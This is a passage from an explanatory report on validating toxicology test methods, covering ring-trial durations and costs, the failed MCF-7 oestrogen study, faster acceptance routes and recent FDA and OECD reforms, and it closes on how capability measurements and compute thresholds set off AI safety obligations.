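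The National Academies describe the link with Tox21 as a possible short-term solution to unused recommendations. The link could give agencies better data on new tests, and taking on fewer projects would let ICCVAM concentrate on tests that agencies wanted. But many recommendations had stalled after the scientific review, when each agency decided what to do. More data would not resolve an agency's objection that a test did not fit its products or legal duties.

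Two campaigning groups, PETA and PCRM (2013), welcomed the extra resources for non-animal methods but wanted NICEATM to put more emphasis on replacing animals completely. They accepted that cell tests still faced many hurdles and suggested that NICEATM could help develop cell systems that break chemicals down as the body does.

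## How long validation has taken and what it has cost

The whole path from the first proposal of a test to an OECD guideline takes about a decade, as critics of formal validation often say, but in well-documented cases the ring trial itself took between less than a year and about three years. Developers spend much of the remaining time getting the protocol to work before the trial, and reviewers and governments spend much of it judging the results and negotiating the guideline afterwards. Abolishing ring trials would therefore save only part of the decade.

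### What the published estimates count

The ten-year estimate from Davenport and colleagues runs from when someone identifies the need for a test through proof of concept, trials in several laboratories, acceptance and publication. They write about how long chemicals persist in the environment, and their example is a guideline on how well microbes break down chemicals in seawater. They point out that the science in a "new" guideline may be more than a decade old.

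*New approach methodologies in human regulatory toxicology* (Schmeisser, Miccoli and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer figure for some non-animal tests, of up to 20 years from invention to regulatory acceptance. This includes the years an inventor may work on a test before proposing it to a regulator, and "up to" means the figure describes the slowest tests, not the typical one. The OECD says only that validation can take "a couple of years or more", which leaves out the invention and most of the committee work, so all three estimates could be true of the same test.

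Dated cases are more informative. Jacobs and colleagues give dates for three tests that they consider quick:

- KeratinoSens uses skin cells that light up when a chemical triggers one of the early steps in a skin allergy.
- The fish gill cell test measures how many cells a chemical kills, as a substitute for exposing live fish.
- kDPRA measures how fast a chemical reacts with a fragment of protein, another early step in skin allergy.

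ECVAM's scientific advisory committee gives a detailed history of the skin-irritation tests (ESAC 2007). At the same meeting, it endorsed two eye tests. One, called BCOP, measures how much a chemical clouds a cow's cornea and makes it leak. The other uses chicken eyes. The remaining test in the table is the mouse test for skin allergy.

| Test | Development and early trials | Ring trial | Scientific review | OECD adoption |
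|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPISKIN (skin irritation) | 1998–2003 | 2003–2006 | April 2007 | 2010 |
| BCOP and chicken eye | – | None; ICCVAM used existing data | April 2007 | 2009 |
| KeratinoSens | – | Mid-2009 to early 2010 | – | 2015 |
| Fish gill cells | – | 2015–2016 | – | 2021 |
| kDPRA | – | Began about three years before adoption | – | 2021 |
| Mouse lymph node | Before 1998 | None; ICCVAM used existing data | September 1998 | April 2002 |

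KeratinoSens and the fish gill test were each adopted about five years after their laboratory work ended, a wait several times as long as the laboratory work itself. For EPISKIN, the guideline came about three years after the European endorsement.

kDPRA was much faster, but it is a variation on an older test that already had an OECD guideline. Reviewers already knew the chemistry and had accepted its relevance to skin allergy. A developer with a completely new kind of test probably shouldn't plan on three years.

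The eye tests needed no new ring trial because ICCVAM could analyse results that laboratories already had. Regulators also don't always wait for validation. By 2004, before either test was validated, European authorities had said that a positive result from either one could be enough to label a chemical a severe eye irritant. ESAC endorsed the tests three years later, but even then only to screen for corrosive and severely irritating chemicals.

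### How the starting point changes the answer

How long EPISKIN's validation took depends on which start and end dates are used. In 1998 an ECVAM task force published a list of ten "challenge chemicals" and invited developers to submit results for them. The OECD guideline came about 12 years after that invitation, and between six and seven years after the formal validation study began on 17 November 2003. ESAC endorsed the test on 27 April 2007, so a European regulator who needed only a scientific finding waited less than three and a half years from the start of the study.

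EPISKIN can accurately be said to have taken either 12 years or three and a half, so people who think validation is too slow can cite the longer figure and its defenders the shorter one. The longer figure is more useful to a government planning to phase out an animal test, and the shorter one to a developer with a finished protocol.

The first five of the 12 years went mostly to prevalidation and fixing the tests that failed it. The task force cleared the revised versions for a formal study in November 2002, and L'Oréal was still improving EPISKIN's protocol in 2003. Cutting the ring trial would not have saved those years, because the test wasn't ready for one.

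### Tests that never reach a guideline

Every test in the table reached a guideline, so the table leaves out the failures. Five tests entered the skin-irritation prevalidation study, but in 2007 ESAC endorsed only EPISKIN as a full replacement. At the same meeting, ESAC declined to endorse RETox, a test for harm to embryos, and wanted more work on two eye tests, one using rabbit eyes and the other hen's eggs. In 2009 ICCVAM decided that two more eye tests, which measure damage to cells and to red blood cells, were not adequately validated for regulatory use. Jacobs and colleagues list two skin-allergy tests that stopped at or before prevalidation, one because its results were poorly reproducible and the other partly because it missed too many allergens.

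Leaving out failures could bias the average duration in either direction. Some tests fail quickly, and including them would lower the average. Others stay unfinished for years and have no end date to count. Recent cases are also likely to look too fast. Among tests that entered a trial in 2018, for example, only the quick ones could have had a guideline by 2021.

The effect on cost is easier to predict. Suppose ten tests enter ring trials at €350,000 each and six reach a guideline. The total is €3.5 million, or about €583,000 per guideline, because it includes the trials of the four tests that failed.

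### What causes the delays

Jacobs and colleagues say delays often start at the beginning, when developers send out a test they haven't finished optimising. One early version of CALUX, a cell test for chemicals that act like oestrogen, gave encouraging results in the developer's laboratory but did not work elsewhere. Its cell line was unstable, which contributed to a delay of about eight years. The developers published that version in 2002 and a more stable cell line in 2005, and reported a successful transfer to other laboratories in 2010.

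Animal tests have the same problem. The comet assay looks for broken DNA in cells taken from live rodents. In one round of prevalidation, the control chemical, which should always damage DNA, tested negative in two laboratories, and five laboratories gave inconsistent results for the coded chemicals. The organisers improved the protocol and went on to full validation. Laboratories then could not reproduce the result for the only new chemical in the set, which is harmful only after the body converts it into something else. Experts therefore reviewed other data on the chemical.

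Other delays begin once a study is under way. *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025) reports that participants in an OECD workshop often attributed long delays to staff changes and the loss of key people or instruments. They also found it hard to get funding, budget properly, and keep the money when the timetable changed. These problems can make one another worse. If a shipment arrives six months late, a technician's contract may run out before the work is finished, and the laboratory must then train someone else.

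Shipping chemicals and samples across borders is itself a problem, so some regions now keep their studies local. This probably saves time, but it makes a trial less likely to reveal problems like the American culture dishes that made embryonic stem cells stick.

Once the laboratory work is done, regulators may still disagree about what the results mean. Schmeisser and colleagues explain that regulators need to agree that a change in cells indicates likely harm in people. KeratinoSens, for example, covers one step in the development of an allergy, so a good ring trial could not show that it could replace the mouse test on its own. Jacobs and colleagues want regulators to decide whether a test is relevant before anyone pays for a ring trial. That would not necessarily shorten the argument, but organisers would avoid spending money on tests that nobody intends to use.

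The last cause is the OECD's adoption schedule. Adoption takes at least two years, which would explain about two of the five years that KeratinoSens and the fish gill test each waited. Scientific review and disagreement over relevance are the most likely explanations for the rest, though Jacobs and colleagues don't break the period down.

### The MCF-7 study

The most expensive documented failure is ICCVAM's study of a test on MCF-7 cells, which come from a human breast cancer and multiply in response to oestrogen. A technician exposes the cells to a chemical for six days, then measures the DNA in the dish to see how much they have multiplied. In one version, extra growth suggests that the chemical mimics oestrogen. In the other, the technician also adds oestrogen, and reduced growth suggests that the chemical blocks it.

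CertiChem, a Texas company, developed the test and nominated it for validation. CertiChem dates its nomination letter to 4 June 2004, but NICEATM (2006) says it arrived on 4 June 2005. The matching day and month suggest that one of the years is a typing error. The company's supporting dossier followed in January 2006.

The study began in CertiChem's laboratories. The Japanese and Korean validation centres then joined NICEATM to run it internationally, and each sponsored a laboratory, one at the Hiyoshi Corporation in Japan and the other at the Korea Food and Drug Administration. CertiChem tested 78 chemicals, and the other two laboratories tested 26 of them.

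NICEATM's *Draft Validation Study Report MCF-7 Cell Proliferation Test Method* (2012) gives the results. The accuracy rows cover only chemicals that had a reference classification and that all three laboratories tested.

| | CertiChem | Hiyoshi | Korea FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimics: repeat tests agreed | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Mimics: correct classification | 17 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
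| Blockers: repeat tests agreed | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Blockers: correct classification | 13 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

The three laboratories agreed on the classification of 19 of 26 chemicals (73%) in the test for mimics and 14 of 26 (54%) in the test for blockers. Only three of the 13 reference chemicals in the blocker test were blockers, so a laboratory that called every chemical negative would have got 10 of 13 right, more than either outside laboratory did.

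One of the errors involved raloxifene, a strong oestrogen blocker that was the standard for comparison in every blocker experiment. Raloxifene was also one of the coded chemicals, and the Korean laboratory classified the coded sample as inactive.

Harrill, who works at the EPA, attributes the failure to a relatively "minor" difference in procedure. The pattern of errors gives this some support. On the 13 reference chemicals in the blocker test, the Japanese and Korean laboratories agreed on 12. They wrongly flagged the same three chemicals and missed the same blocker. Careless laboratories would probably have made different mistakes, so it seems more likely that CertiChem's staff did something that the other two laboratories did not.

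Differences between laboratories can't explain everything. CertiChem's own repeat tests for blockers disagreed on a third of the chemicals. The protocol also required a confirmation test for positive results, usually only one, and it often overturned them. At the Korean laboratory, this happened in 16 of 21 cases. For one known blocker, the first confirmation test was negative at all three laboratories. CertiChem ran a second, which was positive, and the chemical was counted as a correct result. Finding the procedural difference might have fixed the test for mimics, but the test for blockers probably needed more work even in the laboratory that invented it.

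According to Harrill's timeline, the study ended in 2011 for lack of agreement between laboratories, after seven years and more than $4 million. Her timeline includes several years of protocol development, so much of the money may have paid for work before the full trial.

A second oestrogen test, LUMI-CELL, took about as long as MCF-7 and succeeded. ICCVAM's advisers supported validating it as a high priority in 2004, and NICEATM ran a study to standardise the protocol before the ring trial. ICCVAM published its evaluation, *The LUMI-CELL® ER (BG1Luc ER TA) Test Method*, in 2011. Seven years was therefore not unusual for this kind of test, and MCF-7 stands out mainly for its cost and result.

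### What the MCF-7 study prevented

Without the outside laboratories, regulators would have seen only CertiChem's results. CertiChem correctly classified 95% of all the reference chemicals it tested for mimics and 92% of those it tested for blockers. In *A robotic MCF-7:WS8 cell proliferation assay*, Casey, Yang and colleagues reported only CertiChem's data and concluded that the test was at least as good as tests the EPA and the OECD had accepted. Most of them had worked for CertiChem or owned its stock. Even if all their figures are correct, the figures show only how the test performs in one laboratory.

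In the blocker trial, the result for nearly half the chemicals depended on which laboratory ran the test. If the OECD had adopted a guideline on that evidence, a company could have received a false warning because of the laboratory it chose, while a competitor testing the same chemical at another laboratory received none. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, regulators could not have asked for a repeat test, and they might have taken years to notice the pattern.

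The value of avoiding that is hard to estimate, but it could plausibly exceed $4 million. The better criticism is that the organisers could have learned the same thing for much less money. With 54% agreement, a trial of 12 chemicals in the three laboratories should produce five or six disagreements, enough to justify stopping to find out why. Harrill uses the case to argue for checking whether a test is ready before each expensive stage.

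### What a normal study costs

In 2023, the OECD surveyed people who carry out validation studies and received 121 responses from more than 20 countries. From their answers, it estimated that the laboratory work to validate one test costs €200,000 to €500,000, depending on the test's complexity. Harrill gives a similar average of $300,000–500,000. The MCF-7 study cost more than $4 million, over eight times the top of Harrill's range.

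*OECD Stakeholders' Survey and Workshop on Operational and Financial Aspects of Validation* (Gourmelon, 2023) lists the costs organisers have to cover: cells and reagents, buying and coding the chemicals, checking their composition, training the other laboratories, the statistics and the report. Survey respondents named training, the comparison between laboratories, and the purchase, coding and shipping of chemicals among the main drivers of cost. These expenses come largely from involving several laboratories, so a smaller trial would reduce them.

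The OECD calls its estimate rough. The estimate excludes staff costs, which is a big omission because the work consists largely of people repeating experiments. If three laboratories each needed one technician for a year at €80,000, salaries would add €240,000, more than doubling the cost of the cheapest studies. The estimate also covers only one study of one test, so it leaves out the cost of earlier versions that failed.

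Even so, these sums are small beside the €309 million a year that the OECD claims its chemicals work saves. Although that figure is uncertain, a tenth of it would cover the laboratory costs of about 60 studies a year at the top of the range. But whoever organises a study has to pay for it, and the savings are spread across thousands of companies and dozens of governments.

### Who pays

The OECD says that developers struggle to find money for validation. Academic researchers often invent the tests, but repeating the same experiment in several laboratories is hard to publish and does little for a career. Small companies need investors willing to pay for years of work before the test can be sold widely.

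In Europe, the European Commission fully funded early validation studies. Public and private sponsors later shared the cost of validating several skin-allergy tests, and PEPPER, a French platform, still uses this model for tests of hormone-disrupting chemicals. Private sponsors mainly funded the kDPRA study. In the United States and Japan, governments have generally paid for validation.

Jacobs and colleagues think that sharing the funding with a public partner can also keep a study independent, which is harder when a company pays to validate its own product. Private funding affects which tests get validated. A company can recover its costs by selling a kit or a testing service. A test that anyone can run with ordinary supplies may be more useful to regulators, but it is harder for an investor to profit from.

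Large European research projects have filled only part of the gap. They have produced promising tests and done some early validation work, but according to Jacobs and colleagues, they lack the expertise, focus, time and dedicated funding to take a test through to adoption. In a European study of tests for thyroid effects, the participating laboratories have had to fund their own work.

In January 2023 the OECD called for countries to urgently find money to show that tests developed in one laboratory work in others. A large majority of its survey respondents agreed that everyone with an interest in validation should help to pay, not just the developer. Many of them had a financial interest in this answer because they would receive the money. Respondents also accepted that commercial laboratories could take part in validation to learn a test they would later sell, as long as the organisers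 guarded against bias.

The OECD discussed the results at a workshop on 14 and 15 December 2023. Its *Workshop report on operational and financial aspects of validation* points to the need for more public funding, including for independent peer review. It also calls for telling developers more about existing resources and expertise. This would cost little and might help a developer who has never run a ring trial avoid some of the early mistakes that cause long delays.

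### A European forecast from 2005

A forecast from 2005 is another check on how predictable these delays are. As the European Union prepared to ban cosmetics tested on animals from 2009, a group of regulators, OECD representatives and industry experts estimated when non-animal tests would be ready. HBW Insight's *European Report Provides Animal Alternative Test Adoption Timetable* describes the group's report, published that July.

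| Effect | Forecast in 2005 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Skin irritation | EU acceptance by 2007 or 2008 | ESAC endorsement in 2007, OECD guideline in 2010 |
| Skin allergy | Validated set of tests by 2015–2017, EU acceptance by 2017–2019 | First non-animal OECD guidelines in 2015, guideline on combining tests in 2021 |
| Eye irritation | Accepted replacements by about 2011 | Guidelines for some uses from 2009, guideline on combining tests in 2022 |

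The experts did well on skin allergy, though the comparison is rough because they were forecasting acceptance within the EU, which doesn't have to wait for the OECD. They allowed 10–12 years for validation, and the first individual tests had guidelines after ten. The guideline on combining the tests arrived 16 years after the forecast, two years later than their upper estimate for acceptance. KeratinoSens had not started its ring trial when they made the forecast.

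The skin-irritation forecast was right about the science, since ESAC endorsed EPISKIN in 2007. This was an easier prediction because the validation study was already under way. The experts also expected work on fully replacing the rabbit test to continue beyond 2009, partly because the cell tests did not show whether skin would recover.

Their worst prediction was that replacements for the rabbit eye irritation test would be accepted within six years. They correctly doubted that a single test could replace it, and advanced candidates were already available. But BCOP and the chicken-eye test were for identifying severe irritants, and later tests on laboratory-grown tissue were for identifying chemicals that needed no label. Neither group could reliably identify milder irritants, and the rabbit results for those chemicals were too inconsistent to help much in developing a test that could.

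## Shorter routes to acceptance

Validation centres can skip parts of this process in several ways. Some let reviewers reuse old evidence, and others let a test qualify for a narrower purpose. Most provide less assurance than the full process.

### Using results that already exist

In a retrospective assessment, reviewers collect existing laboratory results and calculate the usual scores from them instead of running a ring trial. ICCVAM assessed the mouse test for skin allergy and the cow and chicken eye tests this way.

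This avoids running a new trial, but the reviewers cannot control how the data were produced. The laboratories may have used different versions of the protocol, known which chemicals they were testing, or chosen chemicals for convenience. A laboratory with poor results may never have published them. ICCVAM also warns that the scientific literature favours positive findings, which makes it harder to find chemicals reliably shown to be harmless. Old data may therefore give a decent estimate of a test's sensitivity but a poor one of its specificity.

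Reviewers also can't fill gaps in the data afterwards. For example, nobody could apply the panel's stricter rule to the old mouse-test data. The route works best for a test that many laboratories have used for years because, unlike the developer of a new test, they have records that will show how much their results differ.

### Validating one part at a time

If a developer changes a protocol after a conventional study, the organisers may have to repeat the whole study. Under the modular approach, they assess transfer to other laboratories, reproducibility and accuracy as separate modules, so they can fill gaps in the evidence over time and repeat only the modules that a change affects.

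Corvi, Ahr and colleagues (2005), in *Meeting Report*, proposed using this approach for gene-expression tests, after a workshop that ECVAM, ICCVAM and NICEATM held in Italy in December 2003. These tests use microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Toxicologists hoped to recognise a harmful chemical from the pattern of genes it switched on or off. But manufacturers kept improving the chips, so the chip tested in a study lasting several years might no longer have been on sale when the study ended.

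Under the workshop's plan, the manufacturer would validate each chip once, by confirming which gene sequences were on it and publishing them. Manufacturers and laboratories would then run routine quality checks using shared reference samples. If a developer made a minor change to the test, they would only have to show that the results matched those of the original. A major change would call for new reference materials and a more extensive study. Corvi and colleagues also suggested that bodies such as ECVAM and ICCVAM reassess each test periodically, which could catch a series of small changes that together made it worse.

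They stressed that they wanted only to avoid repeating the finished parts of validation, not to abridge it. This is difficult because somebody has to decide which changes are minor before seeing their effects. Harrill blames the failure of the MCF-7 study on a procedural difference that looked minor.

Each module can also look sound when the whole test isn't. Corvi and colleagues give an example in which scientists reason from chip readings to gene activity, then to a change in a liver enzyme, then to liver damage in animals, and finally to cancer in people. Scientists could validate each link separately. But if each link held for 90% of chemicals and failures were independent, all four would hold for only 66%. A regulator needs that combined figure, and the surest way to get it is to study the complete test.

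In the short term, Corvi and colleagues preferred tests that measure one or a few genes. Laboratories can measure a single gene with older techniques, so the result doesn't depend on a particular chip. The developer loses much of the information in the full pattern but avoids much of the revalidation.

### Performance standards for similar tests

Once a test has a guideline, a company with a similar product can qualify by meeting the test's performance standards. The OECD's *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023), drawing on Guidance Document 34, lists the three parts of these standards: the features that any similar test must share, a minimum list of reference chemicals, and the accuracy and reliability that the new test must reach. Manufacturers of laboratory-grown skin have used this route to add their products to guideline 439.

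The developer avoids a full-sized ring trial and most of the argument about relevance. Corvi and colleagues reason that a test with the same principles, accuracy and reliability as the original should be just as relevant. Such a test should also make the same mistakes. If EPISKIN misses some irritants because its tissue lacks a feature of living skin, a close copy will probably miss them too, and the reference list is unlikely to reveal the problem.

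A short list also lets some weak tests pass by luck. Suppose the list contains ten irritants and a test has to detect eight of them. A test that detects 65% of irritants in general would pass about one time in four, while one that detects 90% would fail about one time in 14.

Another weakness is that developers can see the list in advance. Before the OECD's workshop in December 2022, one reply from the national coordinators warned that developers might train their tests on the reference chemicals. Another idea was to publish a larger pool of chemicals and evaluate each test on a selection from it. This would work much better if someone other than the developer chose the chemicals and coded the samples.

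The workshop also discussed extending performance standards to tests that use different technology to measure the same biological step. Corvi and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2005. Many more tests could then qualify, but the reference chemicals would have to provide more of the evidence because the tests would have less in common.

### Stopping weak tests before the ring trial

Readiness criteria are a checklist that organisers go through before paying for the next stage of a study. They work a little like prevalidation but cost much less, because they rely mainly on the developer's existing records. The French platform PEPPER already has developers complete a questionnaire on the test's reproducibility, past results, written procedures and usefulness to regulators, and on whether they have the time and resources for a validation study.

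According to Harrill, the experts revising Guidance Document 34 have drafted similar templates for cell tests, defined approaches and computer models. Developers would have to identify the critical steps in the protocol, the substances that interfere with it and the main sources of variation. They would also report what happened when another laboratory tried the test and whether anyone independent had checked the data. Harrill expects some of this information to emerge only as a study progresses, so organisers would return to the checklist at several points.

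In the earlier example, ten ring trials at €350,000 each produced six guidelines, at a cost of about €583,000 per guideline. If a checklist had stopped three of the four failed tests before their trials, the cost would have fallen to about €408,000 per guideline. If it had also wrongly stopped one of the good tests, the cost would have been €420,000 per guideline, still a large saving, but regulators would have lost a useful test.

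This route loses very little assurance, since the tests that pass still go through a trial. The main risk is that it rejects good tests from university laboratories, which may not have kept the right records. A checklist can't replace the trial. It might have stopped the MCF-7 test for oestrogen blockers, but probably not the one for oestrogen mimics, because its faults showed only when other laboratories ran it.

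The coordinators were moderately enthusiastic. Discussion groups at the OECD workshop generally thought the existing procedure for judging proposals worked well. They wanted the OECD to explain its expectations to developers more clearly, perhaps with a web-based self-assessment tool, and to avoid making the criteria too prescriptive.

### Defined approaches and the "two out of three" rule

No single non-animal test for skin allergy could replace the mouse test, so in 2021 the OECD adopted guideline 497, which sets out defined approaches for combining such tests. These approaches use fixed rules, without expert judgement.

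The simplest defined approach is called "two out of three". It normally uses these tests:

- The direct peptide reactivity assay measures how much of a chemical binds to fragments of protein. An allergen usually has to bind to proteins in the skin before the immune system reacts to it.
- KeratinoSens measures whether the chemical sets off a defensive response in skin cells.
- The human cell line activation test measures whether it activates cells that resemble the immune cells in skin.

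A laboratory runs any two of the tests. If both are positive, the chemical counts as an allergen, and if both are negative, it doesn't. If they disagree, the laboratory runs the third test and goes with the majority. For example, if the company's solvent binds to protein but has no effect on the skin cells, the result depends on the immune-cell test.

A reading very close to a test's cut-off could easily fall on the other side in a repeat, so the guideline classes it as borderline. The laboratory then needs two clear results that agree, and if it can't get them, the outcome is inconclusive. This prevents some wrong labels, but a company with an inconclusive result has to settle the question another way.

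A majority vote can be more accurate than the tests it combines. If each test were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 90% of the time, and the laboratory would need the third test for about one chemical in three. In practice the tests miss some of the same chemicals, such as those that become allergens only inside the body, so the gain is smaller.

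According to guideline 497, the two-out-of-three approach has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 85% compared with the mouse test, and 89% and 88% compared with human data. The mouse test detects 94% of human allergens but correctly identifies only 22% of the chemicals that don't cause allergy in people. The two-out-of-three approach therefore misses slightly more allergens than the mouse test but gives far fewer false positives. However, the human specificity figures seem to come from very few harmless chemicals. Seven correct results out of eight, for example, would give 88%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 98%.

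The two-out-of-three approach only classifies a substance as an allergen or not. In 2025 the OECD added SARA-ICE, a defined approach that estimates how strong an allergen is. Its statistical model combines results from several tests to estimate the dose that would have a 1% chance of causing an allergy in a person. A manufacturer can use that estimate to work out how much of an ingredient is safe to put in a product.

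Defined approaches save time mainly on the argument over relevance, because no single test has to predict the allergy on its own. Their accuracy can also be assessed from existing results, since anyone who applies a fixed rule to the same readings gets the same answer. The individual tests still had to go through ring trials, and KeratinoSens had completed its own more than a decade before guideline 497.

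Combinations of tests will cost more for complex effects. According to the OECD, the proposed sets of cell tests for thyroid disruption and for harm to the developing brain each contain about 17 or 18 tests. If each test needed a study in the usual range of €200,000–500,000, the laboratory work for one set would cost between €3.4 million and €9 million.

Some participants at the workshop therefore proposed a status called "technical validation" for individual tests. A test would qualify if it had clear biological relevance, gave consistent results over time, worked in at least one laboratory that hadn't used it before, and did well on blinded samples. Reviewers would not have to show that it predicted the final harm by itself. Others wanted more time to consider the proposal, and few supported a lighter process for tests that can't be used on their own.

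### Fitness for a stated use

ICCVAM has moved further from the traditional model than the OECD. Its 2018 strategic roadmap called for more flexibility in how developers establish confidence in a test and for better communication between developers and agencies. Its 2024 report develops these ideas in detail. ICCVAM retired its 1997 validation guidance when it published the report, and it now describes a single strategy for all tests as outdated. The report is advice that agencies do not have to follow.

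ICCVAM wants developers to begin with the context of use, a statement of what the test is for and which regulatory decision it will inform. A company might use a skin-cell test to choose which of 500 possible ingredients to develop, or to decide whether a finished product needs a warning. It makes sense to ask for less evidence for the first use, because a mistake there would lose the company a promising ingredient or waste some work, while a mistake about the warning could injure a customer. Guidance Document 34 already required a stated purpose, but in practice a test meant to become a guideline usually had to go through every stage.

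The report also calls for trials in several laboratories only "if needed", as the last step in ICCVAM's sequence of technical checks. ICCVAM says these trials might be unnecessary or impossible for, for example, large robotic systems that screen chemicals automatically and predictions from machine learning.

It puts more weight on checks within a laboratory. Developers should list every likely source of variation and include control measurements that would reveal each one. Some of these controls belong in every run. For example, technicians can test a known irritant each time and plot the readings on a control chart. If a reading falls outside the usual range, they stop and look for the fault. The chart helps to show whether a particular laboratory ran the test properly that week, which a past ring trial in three laboratories does not show.

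ICCVAM also advises developers to meet regulators before they start validating a test. Many tests begin in university laboratories as research tools, and their inventors may not know what an agency needs. A single meeting could save years of work on a test with no regulatory use, with almost no loss of assurance. There is a small risk that an agency will find it harder to reject a study it helped to design.

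The drawback of validating a test for one use is that the validation may not apply to another. ICCVAM acknowledges that a method may be acceptable under one regulation and not under another, even within the same agency. A company that sells in several markets may then have to justify the same test repeatedly, the problem Mutual Acceptance of Data was meant to solve.

### The revision of Guidance Document 34

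The OECD is trying to add some of this flexibility to its own system. The proposal to revise Guidance Document 34 was made in November 2022, and work began in 2023. ESTIV's session description for a 2026 congress on cell-based toxicology, *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, gives 2027 as the expected completion date. The new version will contain criteria for deciding when a test is ready for validation, peer review or a guideline. It will also give more practical advice on training laboratories and cover defined approaches, which the 2005 version barely addressed.

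Harrill, who helps lead the project, has presented a shorter sequence, with one transfer study in two or more laboratories and one independent review. These would replace prevalidation, a review, a full trial and a second review. She adds that some recent studies have already used only two or three laboratories. The OECD has not adopted this sequence, and the final document may differ.

Dropping the first review would save time without losing much, as long as someone still checks the data before the expensive stage. Reducing the study to two laboratories is riskier, because the organisers need a third to identify an outlier.

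### What American agencies did in 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration has gone furthest. In March 2026 it published draft guidance for drug developers on new approach methodologies. The notice announcing it, FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), lists four things for a company to address: the context of use, the test's relevance to human biology, its technical performance, and whether it is fit for purpose. A test is fit for purpose if it helps the agency's drug reviewers make a decision, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*. For example, a cell test might explain a harmful effect that occurs in people but not in animals.

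A senior official told reporters that "neither validation nor qualification is necessary" for a company to use such a test to support a drug application. Qualification is the FDA's advance agreement that companies can rely on a method for a specific use. Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives* reported the remark without naming the official, at the administration's request.

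Reliability and relevance still matter under this guidance. The FDA calls it a "validation framework", and its announcement says drug reviewers consider data from one of these methods when it "demonstrates reliability and scientific validity" (FDA). But a company can skip the formal process of establishing reliability and relevance before it submits the data. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) explains that reviewers then consider the result alongside the other evidence on the drug.

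This leaves the company with some of the risk that validation would have removed. If the reviewers aren't convinced, it may have to run an animal study after all and lose months. The officials had no plans to offer incentives, such as faster reviews, to companies that submit data from unfamiliar methods. They advised unsure companies to ask their review team first.

On 21 September, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its drug regulations with "nonclinical tests", a category that includes cell tests, computer models and animal studies. The rule removes wording that could suggest only animal data are acceptable, but it doesn't ban animal studies or change how much evidence a company needs. It will take effect on 4 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 7 December, in which case the agency will withdraw the rule and follow the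 slower standard procedure.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would require the FDA to make much the same change within a year of enactment.

The FDA also launched a database of 25 cases in which drug reviewers considered data from new methods. It warns that listing a method there does not mean the method is approved for general use. The examples could still help a cautious company, because they show what kind of evidence other companies submitted and for which decisions.

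The Environmental Protection Agency published a list of new approach methodologies in June 2026, and a way to nominate others. Such a list can at least spare companies some guesswork about which methods an agency will consider.

### Whether the shorter routes are as dependable

Defenders of ring trials argue that developers can't find some faults in their own laboratories, however careful they are. The best evidence for this is Jacobs and colleagues' list of tests that worked for their developers but failed elsewhere. Most of the national coordinators who replied before the OECD workshop similarly thought that tests which are hard to transfer are generally unsuitable for guidelines, because few laboratories could run them. One added that other laboratories need to be able to verify the data.

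The reformers reply that a ring trial is one source of confidence among several. ICCVAM argues that confidence in a test should grow with experience, and that passing one study doesn't establish it permanently. If only one robotic laboratory will ever run a test, disagreement between laboratories is not a practical problem, and good controls can show whether the robot is working.

However, controls reveal only the faults that affect them. In the MCF-7 study, one laboratory misclassified a coded sample of its own comparison chemical. If a single laboratory tests thousands of chemicals, an unnoticed fault there could make all of the results wrong in the same way.

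Whether a ring trial is worth its cost depends largely on who will run the test and who has to accept the result. A trial in several laboratories is a reasonable condition for a guideline that brings Mutual Acceptance of Data. The FDA's reviewers, by contrast, judge one company's data on one drug and can ask for more. If they allow a trial in people, a missed hazard has a fair chance of being found early because doctors will monitor the volunteers closely, which nobody does for people who buy a solvent.

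kDPRA and the revised mouse test were adopted quickly, which is some evidence that shorter routes are faster, at least for tests that resemble an accepted one. The revised Guidance Document 34 isn't finished, and the FDA's guidance was still a draft when it appeared in March, so it is too early to judge how they affect the speed of acceptance.

The evidence on dependability is weaker. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), the agency's account of the first year of its plan, highlights policies that ended some six-month studies in monkeys and that can replace cancer studies using more than 1,000 animals per product. These savings don't show how often the replacement evidence is wrong. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (2026) also reports early success, with challenges remaining.

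A direct comparison would follow tests accepted by each route and count how many later proved unreliable. It would take a long time to produce a clear answer, because regulators accept so few tests. If 20 tests had come through each route, and two from the traditional route and four from the shorter one later proved unreliable, the difference could easily be due to chance.

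## What validating an AI trigger test would involve

Developers and governments already attach obligations to measurements of AI models. Some of these measurements are test scores, and others are only the amount of computation used to train a model.

### How a measurement sets off an obligation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. It sets a High and a Critical level for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

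In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that a model called GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, because the model's preliminary test results were so strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that after further tests the company decided, on 1 September, that Astra had reached that level. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards than any earlier OpenAI model.

Test scores informed that decision, but the framework has no rule that turns a particular score into a Critical rating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests. In toxicology terms, OpenAI published a purpose and a set of categories without a protocol or a prediction model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, so this may change.

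The European Union's AI Act starts with a compute threshold instead, which can be applied without testing a model. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Two people with the same training records should reach about the same total, so the measure can be reliable, but it is only loosely related to what a model can do.

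The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice made this criticism in a statement that accompanies the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote the chapter assuming that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced, and suggested that the European Commission explore thresholds based partly on capabilities.

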